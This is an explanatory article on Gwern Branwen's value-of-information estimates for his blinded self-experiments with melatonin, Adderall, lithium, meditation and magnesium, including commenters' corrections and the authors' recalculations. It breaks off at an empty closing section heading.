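# Gwern's value-of-information calculations for self-experiments

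## How the value of a self-experiment is calculated

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better one can expect a decision to turn out because one learns something before making it. Health economists use it to judge whether a study is worth its budget. In May 2012 the writer Gwern Branwen applied it to the experiments he runs on himself. He estimated in dollars how much each experiment could benefit him and compared that amount with the hours of work it took.

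The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern* episode describes Gwern Branwen as a pseudonymous researcher and writer. On his website, he lists AI, psychology and statistics as his subjects and "blinded self-experiments" among the things he is best known for. Such an experiment resembles a drug trial with a single patient. Gwern prepares active pills and placebos that look the same, lets chance decide which kind he takes on a given day (randomization), keeps himself from knowing which it was (blinding), and records how he slept or worked. He finds out which days were which only afterwards, and then compares them.

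Gwern takes these precautions because he has caught himself making the mistakes they prevent. In van Nostrand and Branwen's *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), he recalls feeling sure that something was working, then unblinding himself and finding that he had taken a placebo that day. He also had a year of records showing a strong correlation in favour of low-level laser therapy, a treatment with weak light. He could not blind himself to a light, so he flipped a coin each time to decide whether to use it, and the effect went to zero. He says his trials also exposed reverse causation, in which a productive day leads him to try the treatment and the treatment then appears to have made the day productive.

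On 18 May 2012, in *Quantified Self recommendations* (2012), Paul Crowley asked the users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, whether "self knowledge through numbers" was worth the effort. Quantified Self is a loose movement of people who measure their own lives in the hope of improving them. Gwern replied that his answer was too long for a comment and linked to his post "Value of Information: 8 examples", which LessWrong's index page *Value of Information* dates to the same day. He wrote in the post that it had taken him all afternoon because he discovered he didn't really understand how to do the calculation. He invited readers to check his work, and several found mistakes.

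### Information and decisions

Gwern starts from the idea that the value of information comes from the decisions it changes. In his example, nobody would pay for a weather forecast for a place they aren't going to visit. If they will travel whatever the weather, the forecast is valuable only as far as it helps them prepare, such as by packing an umbrella.

In the comments he applied the same idea to disasters that could end the world. He argued that humanity should pay billions for a perfect warning of an approaching asteroid, because it could send up spacecraft in response. A collapse of the vacuum is a hypothetical event in which empty space changes state and destroys everything in it. It would be a worse disaster than an asteroid, but he thought it deserved no research unless particle accelerators might cause one, because nobody could act on the warning.

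He judges personal data collection by the same rule. *Zeo sleep self-experiments*, his long page on trials with a headband that records brain activity during sleep, includes a critique of Stephen Wolfram, the mathematician and software entrepreneur. Wolfram had published charts covering his life since 1989, drawn from a third of a million emails and from records of his keystrokes, phone calls and steps. Gwern could find only one case where the data had changed what Wolfram did. Wolfram had learned from an early look at his email that many threads at his company resolved themselves by a certain time of day, so joining them sooner wasted his time.

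### Perfect and imperfect tests

To put a number on a changed decision, one compares the best choice available now with the best choice available after learning. Write *a* for an action, such as taking a pill or leaving it, and θ for the unknown fact on which the right choice depends, such as whether the pill works. NB(*a*, θ) is the net benefit of that action if that is the fact: its gains minus its costs. A person who must choose now can only average each action's net benefit over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and take the action with the highest average. A person who learns θ first can pick the best action for each case. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, the value of a test that is never wrong. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define it in this way:

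```
EVPI = E_θ[ max_a NB(a, θ) ]  −  max_a E_θ[ NB(a, θ) ]
```

Here E_θ means the average over the possible values of θ, and max_a means the best action. The two terms apply these operations in opposite orders. The left term assumes one learns θ before choosing an action, while the right term assumes one must choose a single action for all values of θ.

Real tests can mislead. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the value of a real test that will produce some data Z:

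```
EVSI = E_Z[ max_a E_θ|Z[ NB(a, θ) ] ]  −  max_a E_θ[ NB(a, θ) ]
```

To decide whether to run a test, one goes through every result it might give, revises the probabilities for each, picks the action that then looks best, and averages the values of those actions according to how likely each result is. No real test can be worth more than a perfect one, so the EVPI is an upper limit on the EVSI. Because one can ignore a useless result, the EVSI also cannot fall below zero, as Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*.

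These formulas also cover Gwern's umbrella example. Jackson and colleagues break the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) down by case. Perfect knowledge contributes the difference in net benefit between the two actions if it would reverse the choice, and nothing otherwise. The method assumes a risk-neutral person, who values a 50% chance of $100 the same as a sure $50.

A commenter on Gwern's post gave a small example. A pill costs 1 unit of benefit. It is equally likely to do nothing, for a net value of −1, or to provide 5 units, for a net value of 4.

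| | Pill does nothing (50%) | Pill works (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it untested | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Without a test, taking the pill has an expected value of 1.5 units, so it is worth taking. Knowing for certain whether it works would raise the expected value to 2, so that knowledge is worth 0.5. The whole gain comes from the case in which the pill does nothing and the person stops wasting 1 unit on it. If the pill works, the person would have taken it anyway, so the test doesn't change the decision.

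Our own calculation extends the commenter's example from a perfect test to a fallible one, using the same numbers. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the pill works. Half the time the result is favourable, which raises the chance that the pill works to 90% and makes taking it worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5. The other half of the time the result is unfavourable, and taking the pill would be worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so the person skips it and gets 0. The average is 1.75, which is 0.25 better than taking the pill untested, or half the gain from a perfect test.

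### The shortcut

Gwern did not work through every possible result in this way. For most of his experiments he multiplied three numbers:

```
value = (yearly saving ÷ ln 1.05) × information quality × probability that the result changes what he does
```

The yearly saving is what Gwern would gain each year by acting on the result, in the simplest case the price of a supplement he would stop buying. Information quality measures the experiment's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. He often used the experiment's statistical power for this, which is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. He reasoned that a 99% reliable answer is worth 99% as much as a certain one. The last factor depends on his prior, the probability he gives to a claim before the experiment. If he takes a pill and is 80% sure that it works, he puts the chance of a result that makes him stop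 at 20%.

For a perfect test of a pill that Gwern already takes, the shortcut agrees with the full method. In the commenter's example, it gives a saving of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the test has a 90% chance of being right, the shortcut gives 0.45 while the full calculation gives 0.25, and the overstatement is much more serious for melatonin. The yearly saving also depends on the default action, which is what he would do without the experiment, because a person who does not take the pill saves nothing by learning that it doesn't work.

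Dividing by ln 1.05, the natural logarithm of 1.05 (about 0.0488), converts a yearly amount into a net present value, which is what a stream of future yearly amounts is worth today. Gwern discounts the future at 5% a year, so a dollar that arrives in a year counts as about 95 cents now, and a dollar that arrives in 50 years as about 9 cents. Because later payments shrink steadily, even an endless stream of them adds up to a finite sum. Dividing by ln 1.05 is the same as multiplying by about 20.5, so $10 a year forever is worth $204.9 today. Vaniver, a LessWrong user who wrote a primer on value of information and checked Gwern's figures, recommended explaining the step as a multiplication. Multiplying a small annual gain by 20 can make it worth thinking about.

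Gwern estimated that he had about 50 years left to live. Over that time, $10 a year is worth $182.5, only $22.4 less than the endless stream. By our calculation, payments after the fiftieth year account for about $17 of that gap, and the timing of payments accounts for the other $5. The logarithm treats the money as arriving continuously, while the 50-year sum counts each payment at the end of the year. An endless stream of year-end payments is worth $10 ÷ 0.05 = $200. Gwern knew that the sum was more accurate but kept the simpler formula because he considered all his numbers questionable anyway.

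That was a reasonable choice, but the factor of 20.5 also depends on a bolder implicit assumption, that he would otherwise have taken the supplement for life. If he would have stopped after five years anyway, learning today that it does nothing saves him about $44 by our calculation, not $205.

### From dollars to hours

A self-experiment mostly takes labour, namely filling capsules, keeping records and analysing the data. Gwern therefore divides the experiment's dollar value by $7 an hour, roughly the minimum wage, to get the number of hours it justifies. He valued his melatonin trial at $36.8, which justified about five and a quarter hours. Jackson and colleagues make the equivalent comparison in money. They subtract a study's cost from its EVSI and count the study as worthwhile if the remainder, which they call the expected net benefit of sampling, is positive.

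The low wage is a questionable choice because time is a cost in these calculations, so undervaluing it makes experiments look cheap. Gwern wanted conservative numbers, and he was used to calculations in which a drug saves time, where a low wage keeps the claimed benefit modest. He conceded in the comments that a high wage would probably have been more cautious. At $28 an hour, the melatonin trial would have justified about 80 minutes of his time.

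Gwern also left out the benefit to other people. A reader suggested including it, since he publishes his results, and Gwern said that about a dozen people had started taking melatonin because of his essay. But he said that by slightly cooking figures like that, he could justify practically any experiment, and that a constant multiplier for his audience would never change which of two experiments was better. That is true, but the test in hours is used to decide whether a single experiment is worth the time it takes, and counting ten readers who act on the result could easily change that decision. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate of what the experiment is worth to him, but a conservative one of what it is worth to everyone. He also left out his own enjoyment, and admitted that he would have run some of the experiments just because they were interesting.

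In *Zeo sleep self-experiments*, Gwern writes that a self-experiment should give a confidence "just good enough" to tell whether an idea's expected value exceeds its cost. Any further confidence is useful only for persuading other people. An experiment can therefore be "too good", much as a person can buy too much insurance, such as an extended warranty on a video game console. He asks the reader to imagine two sleeping pills of equal price and safety. Countless trials show that the first makes people fall asleep one minute sooner. The second has only a few small trials behind it, but in the past week it has ended the nightmares the reader has had every few days since childhood. Gwern would take the second.

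The formula for EVSI supports him, because more data push the value of a test towards the EVPI but never past it, while each further night of recording costs about as much as the last. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found this levelling-off when they calculated the value of studies to check a model that predicts death after a heart attack. Beyond about 4,000 patients, additional ones added little. For a supplement that costs $10 a year, if the only gain from quitting is the price of the pills, even a perfect experiment is worth at most $205, or 29 hours at Gwern's wage.

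## Melatonin: a test that could not change the decision

Melatonin is a hormone that regulates the sleep cycle and is sold as a supplement. Gwern had taken it regularly for more than six years, at about $10 a year, before he tested it. He believed it let him sleep about an hour less each night and wake just as refreshed. Some readers doubted this when he claimed it on LessWrong. At Christmas 2010 he received a Zeo, the sleep-recording headband, and began comparing nights with and without melatonin. He estimated the experiment's value only afterwards, as the first example in his 2012 post.

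### The original estimate

Gwern already took melatonin, so only a negative result could save him money. He would then save $10 a year, or $205 in present value. He had neither randomized nor blinded the trial, but he had a lot of data and put his chance of detecting the effect he expected at more than 90%. He therefore subtracted 10% for imperfect information, leaving $184. Since he was 80% confident that melatonin worked, he multiplied this by the remaining 20% to get 0.2 × $184 = $36.8, or 5.25 hours of work.

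Gwern guessed that he had spent 10 to 15 hours on the trial, much of it on screenshots and analysis. That is $70 to $105 of his time, so the experiment ran at a loss. He concluded that a long experiment may not be worth it when a substance is cheap and one is confident it works.

The $36.8 figure is wrong, but the lesson still holds. Vaniver pointed out in the comments that $205 is the value of a perfect negative result, which Gwern expected only 20% of the time. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 0.2 × $205 = $41, or just under six hours of his time. If only the price of the pills was at stake, no ten-hour trial could have paid for itself, however well he designed it.

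Vaniver also thought that 80% was low for someone with Gwern's experience, unless the question was whether melatonin *still* worked. Gwern agreed that this question was a major reason for the test, because the body can build up tolerance to a supplement and he was sure only that melatonin had worked for him in the past.

### Acting on a negative result

Vaniver's larger objection was to the 10% deduction. In place of an eyeballed multiplier he wanted a decision tree, with a branch for each result the experiment might give. He took "more than 90%" to mean a test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not melatonin works. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the belief that should remain after a negative result:

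```
P(works | negative) = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%
```

The upper figure is the chance that melatonin works and the test misses the effect. The lower figure also includes the chance that melatonin does nothing and the test finds no effect.

Whether 17% is low enough to quit depends on how much melatonin is worth if it works. In his essay *Melatonin*, Gwern valued the hour saved at $6.55, the federal minimum wage in 2008, and calculated a gain of $2,350.60 a year. By our reconstruction, this is 365 × ($6.55 − $0.11), where the 11 cents are one cent for the pill and ten cents for the effort of remembering it. A 17% chance of gaining $2,350 is worth far more than $10, so Vaniver concluded that Gwern should keep taking melatonin even after a negative result.

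In the calculation below, we fill in the tree with a gain of $2,350.60 a year if melatonin works and a loss of $10 if it doesn't.

| | Chance of this result | Belief that melatonin works | Yearly value of taking it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 80% | $1,878 | Take it |
| Positive result | 77% | 99% | $2,320 | Take it |
| Negative result | 23% | 17% | $401 | Take it |

The two results average $1,878 a year when weighted by their probabilities, the same as he expects without a test. The EVSI is zero because he would do the same thing whatever he found.

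The shortcut gives $36.8 because it includes the savings from correct negatives but not the losses from false ones. Suppose Gwern quit after every negative result. In 19% of cases he would stop taking useless melatonin and save $10 a year, which averages $1.90 across all cases. In 4% of cases he would stop taking melatonin that worked and lose $2,350 a year, which averages $94. Overall, he would lose about $92 a year, or nearly $1,900 in present value. Reducing the $205 by a tenth doesn't account for this, because a false negative costs 235 times as much as a correct negative saves.

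Organisations that test new policies can make the same mistake. In *Estimating the Value of Evidence-Based Decision Making*, Abadie, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) model a decision-maker who runs a study before choosing whether to launch a policy. They find that evidence can have a negative expected value, even before counting the cost of the study, if the decision-maker acts only on statistical significance, meaning whether the data would be surprising if there were no effect. They also show that, when the possible payoffs follow a bell curve, evidence is worth most if the policy's expected payoff equals its cost, and worth less the further apart the two are. For melatonin, Gwern expected a benefit of almost $1,900 a year from $10 worth of pills.

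That benefit rests mainly on Gwern's own impression. *Melatonin* cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Brzezinski and colleagues, in which people on melatonin fell asleep 4 minutes sooner than people on placebo and slept about 13 minutes longer. Neither figure shows that anyone needed an hour less sleep. Gwern wrote that his estimate would have to be off by three or four orders of magnitude before melatonin stopped being a good deal. That overstates the margin, because dividing $2,350 by 235 already gives $10.

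Even so, a much smaller benefit would leave the decision unchanged. We calculate that one negative result from a 95% accurate test justifies quitting only if melatonin that works is worth less than about $58 a year, or a minute and a half a night with time valued at $6.55 an hour.

Harm could change Gwern's decision more easily than a small benefit could. A reader of the post pointed out that if Gwern discovered a bad side effect, quitting would save him much more than the price of the pills. Melatonin would have to cost him about $495 a year in the cases where it doesn't help him for a single negative result to justify quitting at his $2,350 valuation. Vaniver suggested looking for harm and measuring how much time melatonin saved. An experiment that did either could therefore have been worth more than one that tested only whether melatonin worked.

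### Gwern's reply

Gwern replied that he hadn't realized he was assuming he would stop buying a supplement as soon as a test came out negative. He promised to reword the melatonin section and add a footnote. He also softened his claim that a 99% reliable answer is worth 99% as much as a certain one, and *Zeo sleep self-experiments* says only that it is "still worth a lot". But that is still too generous for melatonin. A negative result from a test that was right 99% of the time would leave him 4% confident that melatonin works, which is enough to justify buying the pills, so that test would also be worth nothing.

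On the same page, Gwern now calls $205 the "best-case" value and tells the reader to "assume" that he quits after a negative result. In the promised footnote, he says a real analyst would use the result to recalculate the value of taking melatonin, but that he makes the assumption in all his calculations for simplicity. The $36.8 and the 5.25 hours remain in the text.

The footnote also miscalculates 17% of $2,350 as $117, when it is about $400. He may have multiplied by the test's 5% error rate instead of the revised belief, which would give about $117. His conclusion that he would keep taking melatonin is correct with either number.

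He then calculated that a second negative result would lower his belief from 17% to about 1%, at which point melatonin would have an expected value of $25.7 a year against a cost of $10. He wrote that the remaining profit was too small to entice him, given possible long-term health effects that he found hard to quantify.

If only money counted, he would need a third negative result to change his decision. The break-even belief is $10 ÷ ($2,350.60 + $10), or about 0.4%, and three negatives in a row would lower his belief to 0.06%. We calculate that running up to three such tests, stopping at the first positive, is worth about $30, or a little over four hours of his time. He would expect to run 1.4 tests at 10 hours each, or 14 hours of work. The calculation also assumes that each test's errors are independent, but repeating an unblinded trial on the same person with the same headband would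 probably repeat some of the same errors.

### Statistical power and false negatives

Vaniver used 5% for both kinds of error, and warned that a serious calculation should examine whether the two rates should be equal. In a later comment, the LessWrong user max eastwood asked why the formula used 0.05 for the chance of missing a real effect. By convention, 5% is the false-positive rate, the chance that a useless pill appears to work. The false-negative rate, the chance that the test misses a pill that works, is 1 minus the statistical power.

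With 80% power, a common target in research, the test misses a real effect 20% of the time. A negative result then lowers Gwern's belief from 80% to 46%, rather than to 17%. With his own figure of 90% power, his belief falls to about 30%. The table extends the calculation to more powerful tests, keeping the false-positive rate at 5%.

| Statistical power | Belief after a negative result | Yearly value of continuing |
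|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | $1,069 |
| 90% | 30% | $689 |
| 95% | 17% | $401 |
| 99% | 4% | $85 |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | About $0 |

A single negative result can justify quitting melatonin only if the trial's false-negative rate is about 0.1% or lower. Abadie and colleagues criticise the usual power targets for ignoring the gains and losses that follow from a decision, and melatonin is an extreme example. Most researchers would be satisfied with 90% power, which means missing a real effect 10% of the time, but that rate would have to be about a hundred times lower before Gwern should act on a negative result.

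Gwern's 80% prior was a guess. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes that when the evidence allows more than one set of probabilities, an analyst should calculate the value of information under each and report the lowest and highest values. *Melatonin* includes about 100 readers' reports, of which Gwern counted roughly 60% as positive. Using 60% as the prior instead doubles the EVPI to $82, or almost 12 hours, which would cover the low end of the time he spent. But the EVSI of one 95% accurate test stays at zero for every prior above about 7.5%, so the result hardly depends on his confidence in melatonin.

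The cost of taking a useless pill matters more. In *Melatonin*, Gwern valued the effort of taking it at ten cents a night, but his value-of-information estimate includes only the price of the pills. With the effort included, useless melatonin costs him about $46.50 a year, the EVPI rises to roughly $190, and the break-even belief rises to about 2%. It would then take two negative results to make him stop.

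### What the trial found

Gwern planned to alternate nights with and without melatonin, but he sometimes forgot which night it was, and the headband lost many recordings because of a loose connection. From mid-February 2011 he took melatonin almost every night, including on a trip to San Francisco when he slept on a couch. The nights with melatonin therefore came disproportionately from a later period and different conditions. He also knew each night whether he had taken melatonin. As he noted, after six years of regular use, worse sleep without melatonin could have been a kind of withdrawal.

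Gwern's page reports two contradictory results for total sleep. The averages from Zeo's website show 54 minutes less sleep on melatonin nights, which he called surprisingly close to his original estimate of an hour. His regression shows 9.7 minutes more. Melatonin is the only explanatory variable in his published code, so the regression doesn't adjust for related variables, although Gwern, discussing another sleep measure, suggests that it does. Its estimate is just the difference in average sleep between nights with and without melatonin. The two figures must therefore come from different sets of nights or different ways of labelling them, and the page doesn't explain which.

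He also didn't decide in advance which direction of change would count as failure. He welcomed the 54-minute fall as a sign that he needed less sleep, but marked the 9.7-minute increase as "better" in his table of regression results. A commenter asked how he could tell a reduced need for sleep from simply losing sleep, as one would on a stimulant. His ratings of how he felt in the morning are the closest the data come to an answer. They averaged 3.17 with melatonin and 2.95 without, on a scale where 3 meant fine and 4 meant good, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

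The regression showed no statistically significant difference across the nine measures together (p = 0.69). If melatonin had no effect, differences at least this large would occur 69% of the time. Gwern fell asleep about 5 minutes sooner on melatonin, in line with the published trials, but that was not significant either.

The trial was also much less powerful than he had assumed. At Vaniver's urging, Gwern calculated that he needed 53 pairs of nights for an 85% chance of detecting the difference he had observed, and he thought he had fewer than 50. The regression used even fewer nights. We infer from its published standard errors that it included 46 nights with melatonin and 21 without. With that sample, a real change of 50 minutes in total sleep would have reached statistical significance a little over 40% of the time. A negative result from a test this weak should lower an 80% belief only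 to about 71%.

We calculate that the 95% confidence interval around the regression estimate runs from 45 minutes less sleep to 65 minutes more, which narrowly excludes the 50-minute reduction that *Melatonin* attributes to the Zeo recordings. Gwern nevertheless lists "melatonin improves my sleep" among the findings at the top of the Zeo page. He wrote that any further trial would definitely be double-blind. In a February 2026 discussion with van Nostrand about which habits he had kept from his experiments, Gwern said that he still used melatonin.

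## Adderall, lithium and meditation: what the answer would change

Gwern's melatonin estimate at least started from the right default, because he already took melatonin and could save money by stopping. In the same 2012 post, he applied the formula to Adderall, a prescription amphetamine stimulant, although he didn't use it regularly and had no such spending to cut.

### Adderall

Gwern had paid about $4 per Adderall pill. He thought that even if the drug solved all his problems, he should leave days between uses so his body didn't adapt to it. He assumed 50 uses a year, which would cost $200 annually, or $4,099 in present value. He gave it a 50% chance of being useful to him, because he suspected it would be too strong and knew its reputation for making people work hard on unimportant things.

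For the trial he prepared 10 active pills and 10 placebos and took them in random order without knowing which was which. He made notes on how productive he was, and the next day he guessed what he had taken before breaking the seal to find out. He did no formal statistics and no power calculation, so he marked the information quality down to 25%:

```
$4,099 × 0.50 × 0.25 = $512
```

At $7 an hour, that justifies 73 hours of work, but the trial took him an hour or two. He concluded that "anything you are doing expensively is worth testing extensively".

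His guesses were clearly better than chance, which persuaded him that Adderall affected him, mostly for the better. But he also had three terrible nights of sleep within a few weeks. Because of those nights and the price, he decided that Adderall wasn't worth taking.

Guessing correctly is weak evidence of a benefit, since a person can feel a stimulant without getting more done. The design also made guessing easier, because Gwern learned the answer after each guess and could have kept track of how many pills of each kind remained. By our calculation, someone who felt nothing but kept count would average 12.3 correct guesses out of 20 instead of 10. A reader also said that long-term users often stop noticing the side effects while the drug still helps them focus, so a good trial would compare stable periods of several weeks instead of single days.

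### What a failed trial saves

Vaniver objected that Gwern was considering a new drug, not an old habit. If he never tries Adderall, he gains and loses nothing. If he tries it and it fails, he has lost the $40 he spent on ten pills. If it succeeds, he gains X, the present value of a lifetime of extra productivity minus any long-term side effects, but he must also pay the $40 and then $4,099 for future pills. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth:

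```
0.5 × (−$40) + 0.5 × (X − $40 − $4,099) = 0.5 × (X − $4,179)
```

The trial is therefore worth running only if X exceeds $4,179. That is $80 more than the lifetime cost of the pills, because he is certain to spend the $40 but has only an even chance of earning it back. Vaniver added that the $40 should be higher, to include the time for analysis and some allowance for permanent side effects.

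The threshold is easier to judge per use. We calculate that $4,179 over a lifetime corresponds to about $4.08 for each of the 50 uses a year, or 35 minutes of work at Gwern's wage, so an Adderall day would have to produce at least that much extra. Vaniver pointed out that such a figure also helps in designing the experiment, which can then test whether the benefit reaches a certain size and not just whether the drug "works". He suggested listing several possible levels of benefit and assigning each a probability.

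Gwern's formula also wrongly assigns a trial more value when the drug costs more. He mentioned that he could have paid as much as $10 a pill, and at that price the formula values the same trial at $1,281. But a more expensive drug is less likely to be worth taking up. The higher figure makes sense only for someone already paying $10 a pill.

To illustrate how much the default action matters, we use our own example, in which X is $6,000 and the test is perfect. The example leaves out the $40.

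| Default action | Value without a test | Value with a perfect test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take Adderall | $0 | $950 | $950 |
| Take it 50 times a year | −$1,100 | $950 | $2,050 |

The non-user gains if the test shows that the drug works, and the user gains if it shows that it doesn't. The user's gain is about twice as large, but he could have had $1,100 of it by quitting without the test, because at these odds taking the drug loses money on average. The EVPI compares the test with the best choice available without it, so it is $950 for both of them. Subtracting the $40 leaves the non-user with the $910 that Vaniver's formula gives.

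Gwern's trial was far from perfect. With X at $6,000, a favourable result should persuade a non-user only if it raises his belief that the drug works above 68%. An information quality of 25% could mean that the test is a quarter of the way from coin-flipping to certainty, and so is right 62.5% of the time. A favourable result would then raise his belief only to 62.5%, which is below the 68% he needs, so the trial would be worth nothing.

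Another reader had asked whether Gwern was ignoring the benefits of things that work. Gwern answered that he had already counted them, since he wouldn't be using something unless he expected it to be worthwhile. That answer is fair for melatonin but not for Adderall. In the same discussion, he said he had plenty of money for supplements and lacked only good candidates. If so, the main reason to test a new supplement is the chance of finding a good one, and his formula gives that chance no value. He told Vaniver that he would need to think about the Adderall point, and his site now links to Vaniver's comment.

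The post has a similar omission for modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness. Gwern ran eight blinded, randomized days to see whether it energized him in the daytime. He rarely used it that way and expected to find no effect, so he judged the information nearly worthless without calculating its value. Giving up a rare use would indeed save him little, but he left out the possibility that modafinil did energize him, in which case he might have used it more.

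His page *Modafinil* better handles the similar question of whether to take a genetic test before trying a drug. One study had found that modafinil did much more for sleep-deprived people with one version of a gene than for those with another. A consumer genetic test cost $100 to $200, and a buyer could easily spend that much on the drug. Gwern concluded that the result would matter only to someone on the "razor's edge" of trying modafinil or not, because nobody appeared to have followed up the study and several users had told him their experience was the opposite of what their genes predicted. Similarly, weak evidence can change the decision about Adderall only if X is close to the point at which taking it untested breaks even.

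### Lithium

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder. Gwern tested a supplement that contains far less of it and costs about $10 a year. Some research suggested that small amounts improve mood and impulse control in ordinary people, but part of it was only observational. He was 40% confident that the supplement had a large effect, and he expected his trial to have at least a 75% chance of detecting one:

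```
($10 ÷ ln 1.05) × 0.75 × 0.40 = $61.4
```

This justifies almost nine hours. Making the pills took less than one, and he expected to spend most of his time on the analysis.

Gwern multiplied the saving by the probability that the supplement didn't work in his melatonin estimate, but by the probability that it did work in his lithium estimate. The choice doesn't affect the Adderall estimate because both probabilities were 50%. If the gain from the lithium trial is the money he would save by giving up a useless pill, he should have used the 60% probability that lithium didn't work, and the formula gives $92, or 13 hours.

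Gwern doesn't say in the post whether he was already taking lithium. If he wasn't, his probabilities make sense, because 0.75 × 0.40 is the 30% chance that lithium has a large effect and the trial detects it. But a non-user who gets that result starts buying lithium, so he spends $10 a year instead of saving it. In return he gets a better mood, which the formula leaves out.

The value of the trial therefore depends on what the better mood is worth. The table gives our calculation for several amounts, using Gwern's 40% belief and 75% power, and a 5% chance that useless lithium appears to work. We assume that without the trial he would make whichever choice looked better.

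| Yearly benefit if lithium works | Best choice without a trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Leave it | $25 |
| $25 | Either | $86 |
| $50 | Take it | $35 |
| $67 or more | Take it | $0 |

Gwern's $61.4 is within this range, but only by luck. The trial is worth most when the benefit is $25 a year, because a 40% chance of $25 equals the $10 price. At $67 and above, as with melatonin, lithium would still be likely enough to work after a negative result to justify the $10. A large improvement in mood would surely be worth more than $67 a year, so on these figures his only reason to run the trial was to look for harm. The table leaves out side effects, a serious omission for a substance that is toxic in large amounts.

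The trial was part of a larger plan. Gwern had kept putting it off because it would take about 360 days. Then someone suggested a factorial experiment, which tests several treatments over the same period, with a random selection of them used each day. Every day provides data on every treatment, and the same record-keeping serves them all. The plan included lithium, meditation and the colour of his laptop screen. He paused the lithium part for several months to run another experiment, but eventually finished it. *Zeo sleep self-experiments* lists among its findings that lithium doesn't affect his sleep. He later reused the trial's method for the first of the blinded trials in *Magnesium Self-Experiments*.

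### Meditation

Gwern found meditation useful when he couldn't focus, but he did less of it than he might have because each session took half an hour. Some meditators say they need less sleep. If two minutes of meditation replaced one minute of sleep, a 30-minute session would reduce his free time by only 15 minutes. If it replaced none, he would lose the full 30. For someone who meditates two days out of three, the 15-minute difference adds up to 61 hours a year, or $427 at minimum wage.

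He was 60% confident that meditation reduces the need for sleep and gave his year-long experiment a 60% chance of detecting the reduction:

```
($427 ÷ ln 1.05) × 0.60 × 0.60 = $3,150
```

On the Zeo page, Gwern replaced the second 60% with 55%, which lowers the value to $2,888. The 55% comes from a power calculation based on a study in India, in which long-term meditators who meditated two to three hours a day slept 5.2 hours, while comparable people slept 7.8. Assuming three hours of meditation, Gwern calculated that each hour replaced about 52 minutes of sleep, so 20 minutes would replace about 17. His sleep varied so much from night to night that 180 pairs of nights gave him only a 55% chance of detecting a change that small, which he called "awful". The dollar estimate assumes a change of only 15 minutes, which we calculate he would have had about a 45% chance of detecting.

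The study was also weak evidence that meditation was the cause. As Gwern noted, people who need little sleep have more time to meditate.

Gwern compared the $2,888 with the cost of about 180 sessions. If meditation saved no sleep, he would waste 15 minutes per session, or 45 hours worth $315. He concluded that the experiment was worth running even after adding the time for design and analysis.

Gwern again uses the probability of the wrong outcome. He loses the $427 a year if meditation *doesn't* replace sleep, and he gave that a 40% chance. Correcting this alone reduces the value to $1,925. But the calculation also assumes that he would otherwise meditate regularly, and he had said that the time it took was putting him off. In that case, the useful discovery would be that meditation takes less time than he feared, because he could then do more of it.

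In either case, the decision depends on how many minutes of his time a session is worth to Gwern, which he didn't estimate. The experiment can change his decision only if a session is worth between 15 and 30 minutes. Below that range, he shouldn't meditate even if it does replace sleep, and above it, he should meditate regardless.

Testing meditation is most useful if a session is worth 21 minutes to him, which is also its average cost at his odds (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 30). We calculate that a perfect test would then be worth about $2,100, and his own experiment, with 55% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about $1,050. His estimate of $2,888 for an imperfect test is therefore more than even a perfect test could be worth. His experiment would be worth its $315 cost only if he valued a session at between about 17 and 23 minutes.

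In July 2012 an unexpected house move disrupted Gwern's routine, and he couldn't keep randomizing his meditation sessions. The Zeo page lists no finding about meditation. None of his estimates allowed for the chance that he wouldn't finish an experiment, which is considerable when the experiment requires daily effort for a year.

### Treadmill and magnesium

Gwern's later judgements pay more attention to what a result would lead him to do differently. In June 2012 he got a free treadmill and began walking on it while he worked at his computer. He planned an experiment to test whether this made him less productive, using the roughly 330 days left in his factorial year. He calculated a 75% chance of detecting a drop in productivity of about 0.24 standard deviations, a measure of how much his productivity normally varied from day to day. But he valued the exercise so much that he would give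 up the treadmill only for a drop of at least 0.4, which he thought highly unlikely. He could then sell it for about $100.

Gwern did not calculate the value of information, but his best guess was that it was negative. He must have meant after subtracting the cost of the experiment. He went ahead because he found the question interesting and thought others might too.

Gwern had noticed that he had better days when he took a magnesium supplement, so in 2013 he began a blinded, randomized trial of about 200 days. His daily ratings of mood and productivity, a rough measure, rose at first and then fell, and on average they were worse with magnesium. He then discovered that he had misread a label and taken much more magnesium in the second part of the trial than in the first. A second trial, with a smaller dose, ran from 2014 to 2016 and also suggested harm. When he combined the two trials, he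 found an almost 100% probability that magnesium lowered his ratings.

Gwern concluded that the result of his magnesium experiment was "ex post, worthless". He wouldn't have taken magnesium by default, and he learned that he shouldn't take it, so the value of information was zero. He allowed only that readers might find it useful.

This is Vaniver's point about the default action, but Gwern applies it after seeing the result. He calculated the value from the one result he got, not from all the results he might have got. Before the second trial, he wrote in *Magnesium citrate experiment*, a post on the Quantified Self forum, that he wanted to see whether a smaller amount would give him the benefit without the harm. If it had, he would presumably have started taking magnesium, and that possibility gave the trial some value.

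Avoiding magnesium was also probably not his default before the first trial, when both his records and his first impressions were favourable. If he would otherwise have kept taking it, the trial let him avoid a supplement that was making his days slightly worse. He wrote that the result was very troubling because the harm was too small to notice without a blinded trial or systematic records, which few people who take magnesium have.

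## Vitamin D, screen colour and LSD: estimates against outcomes

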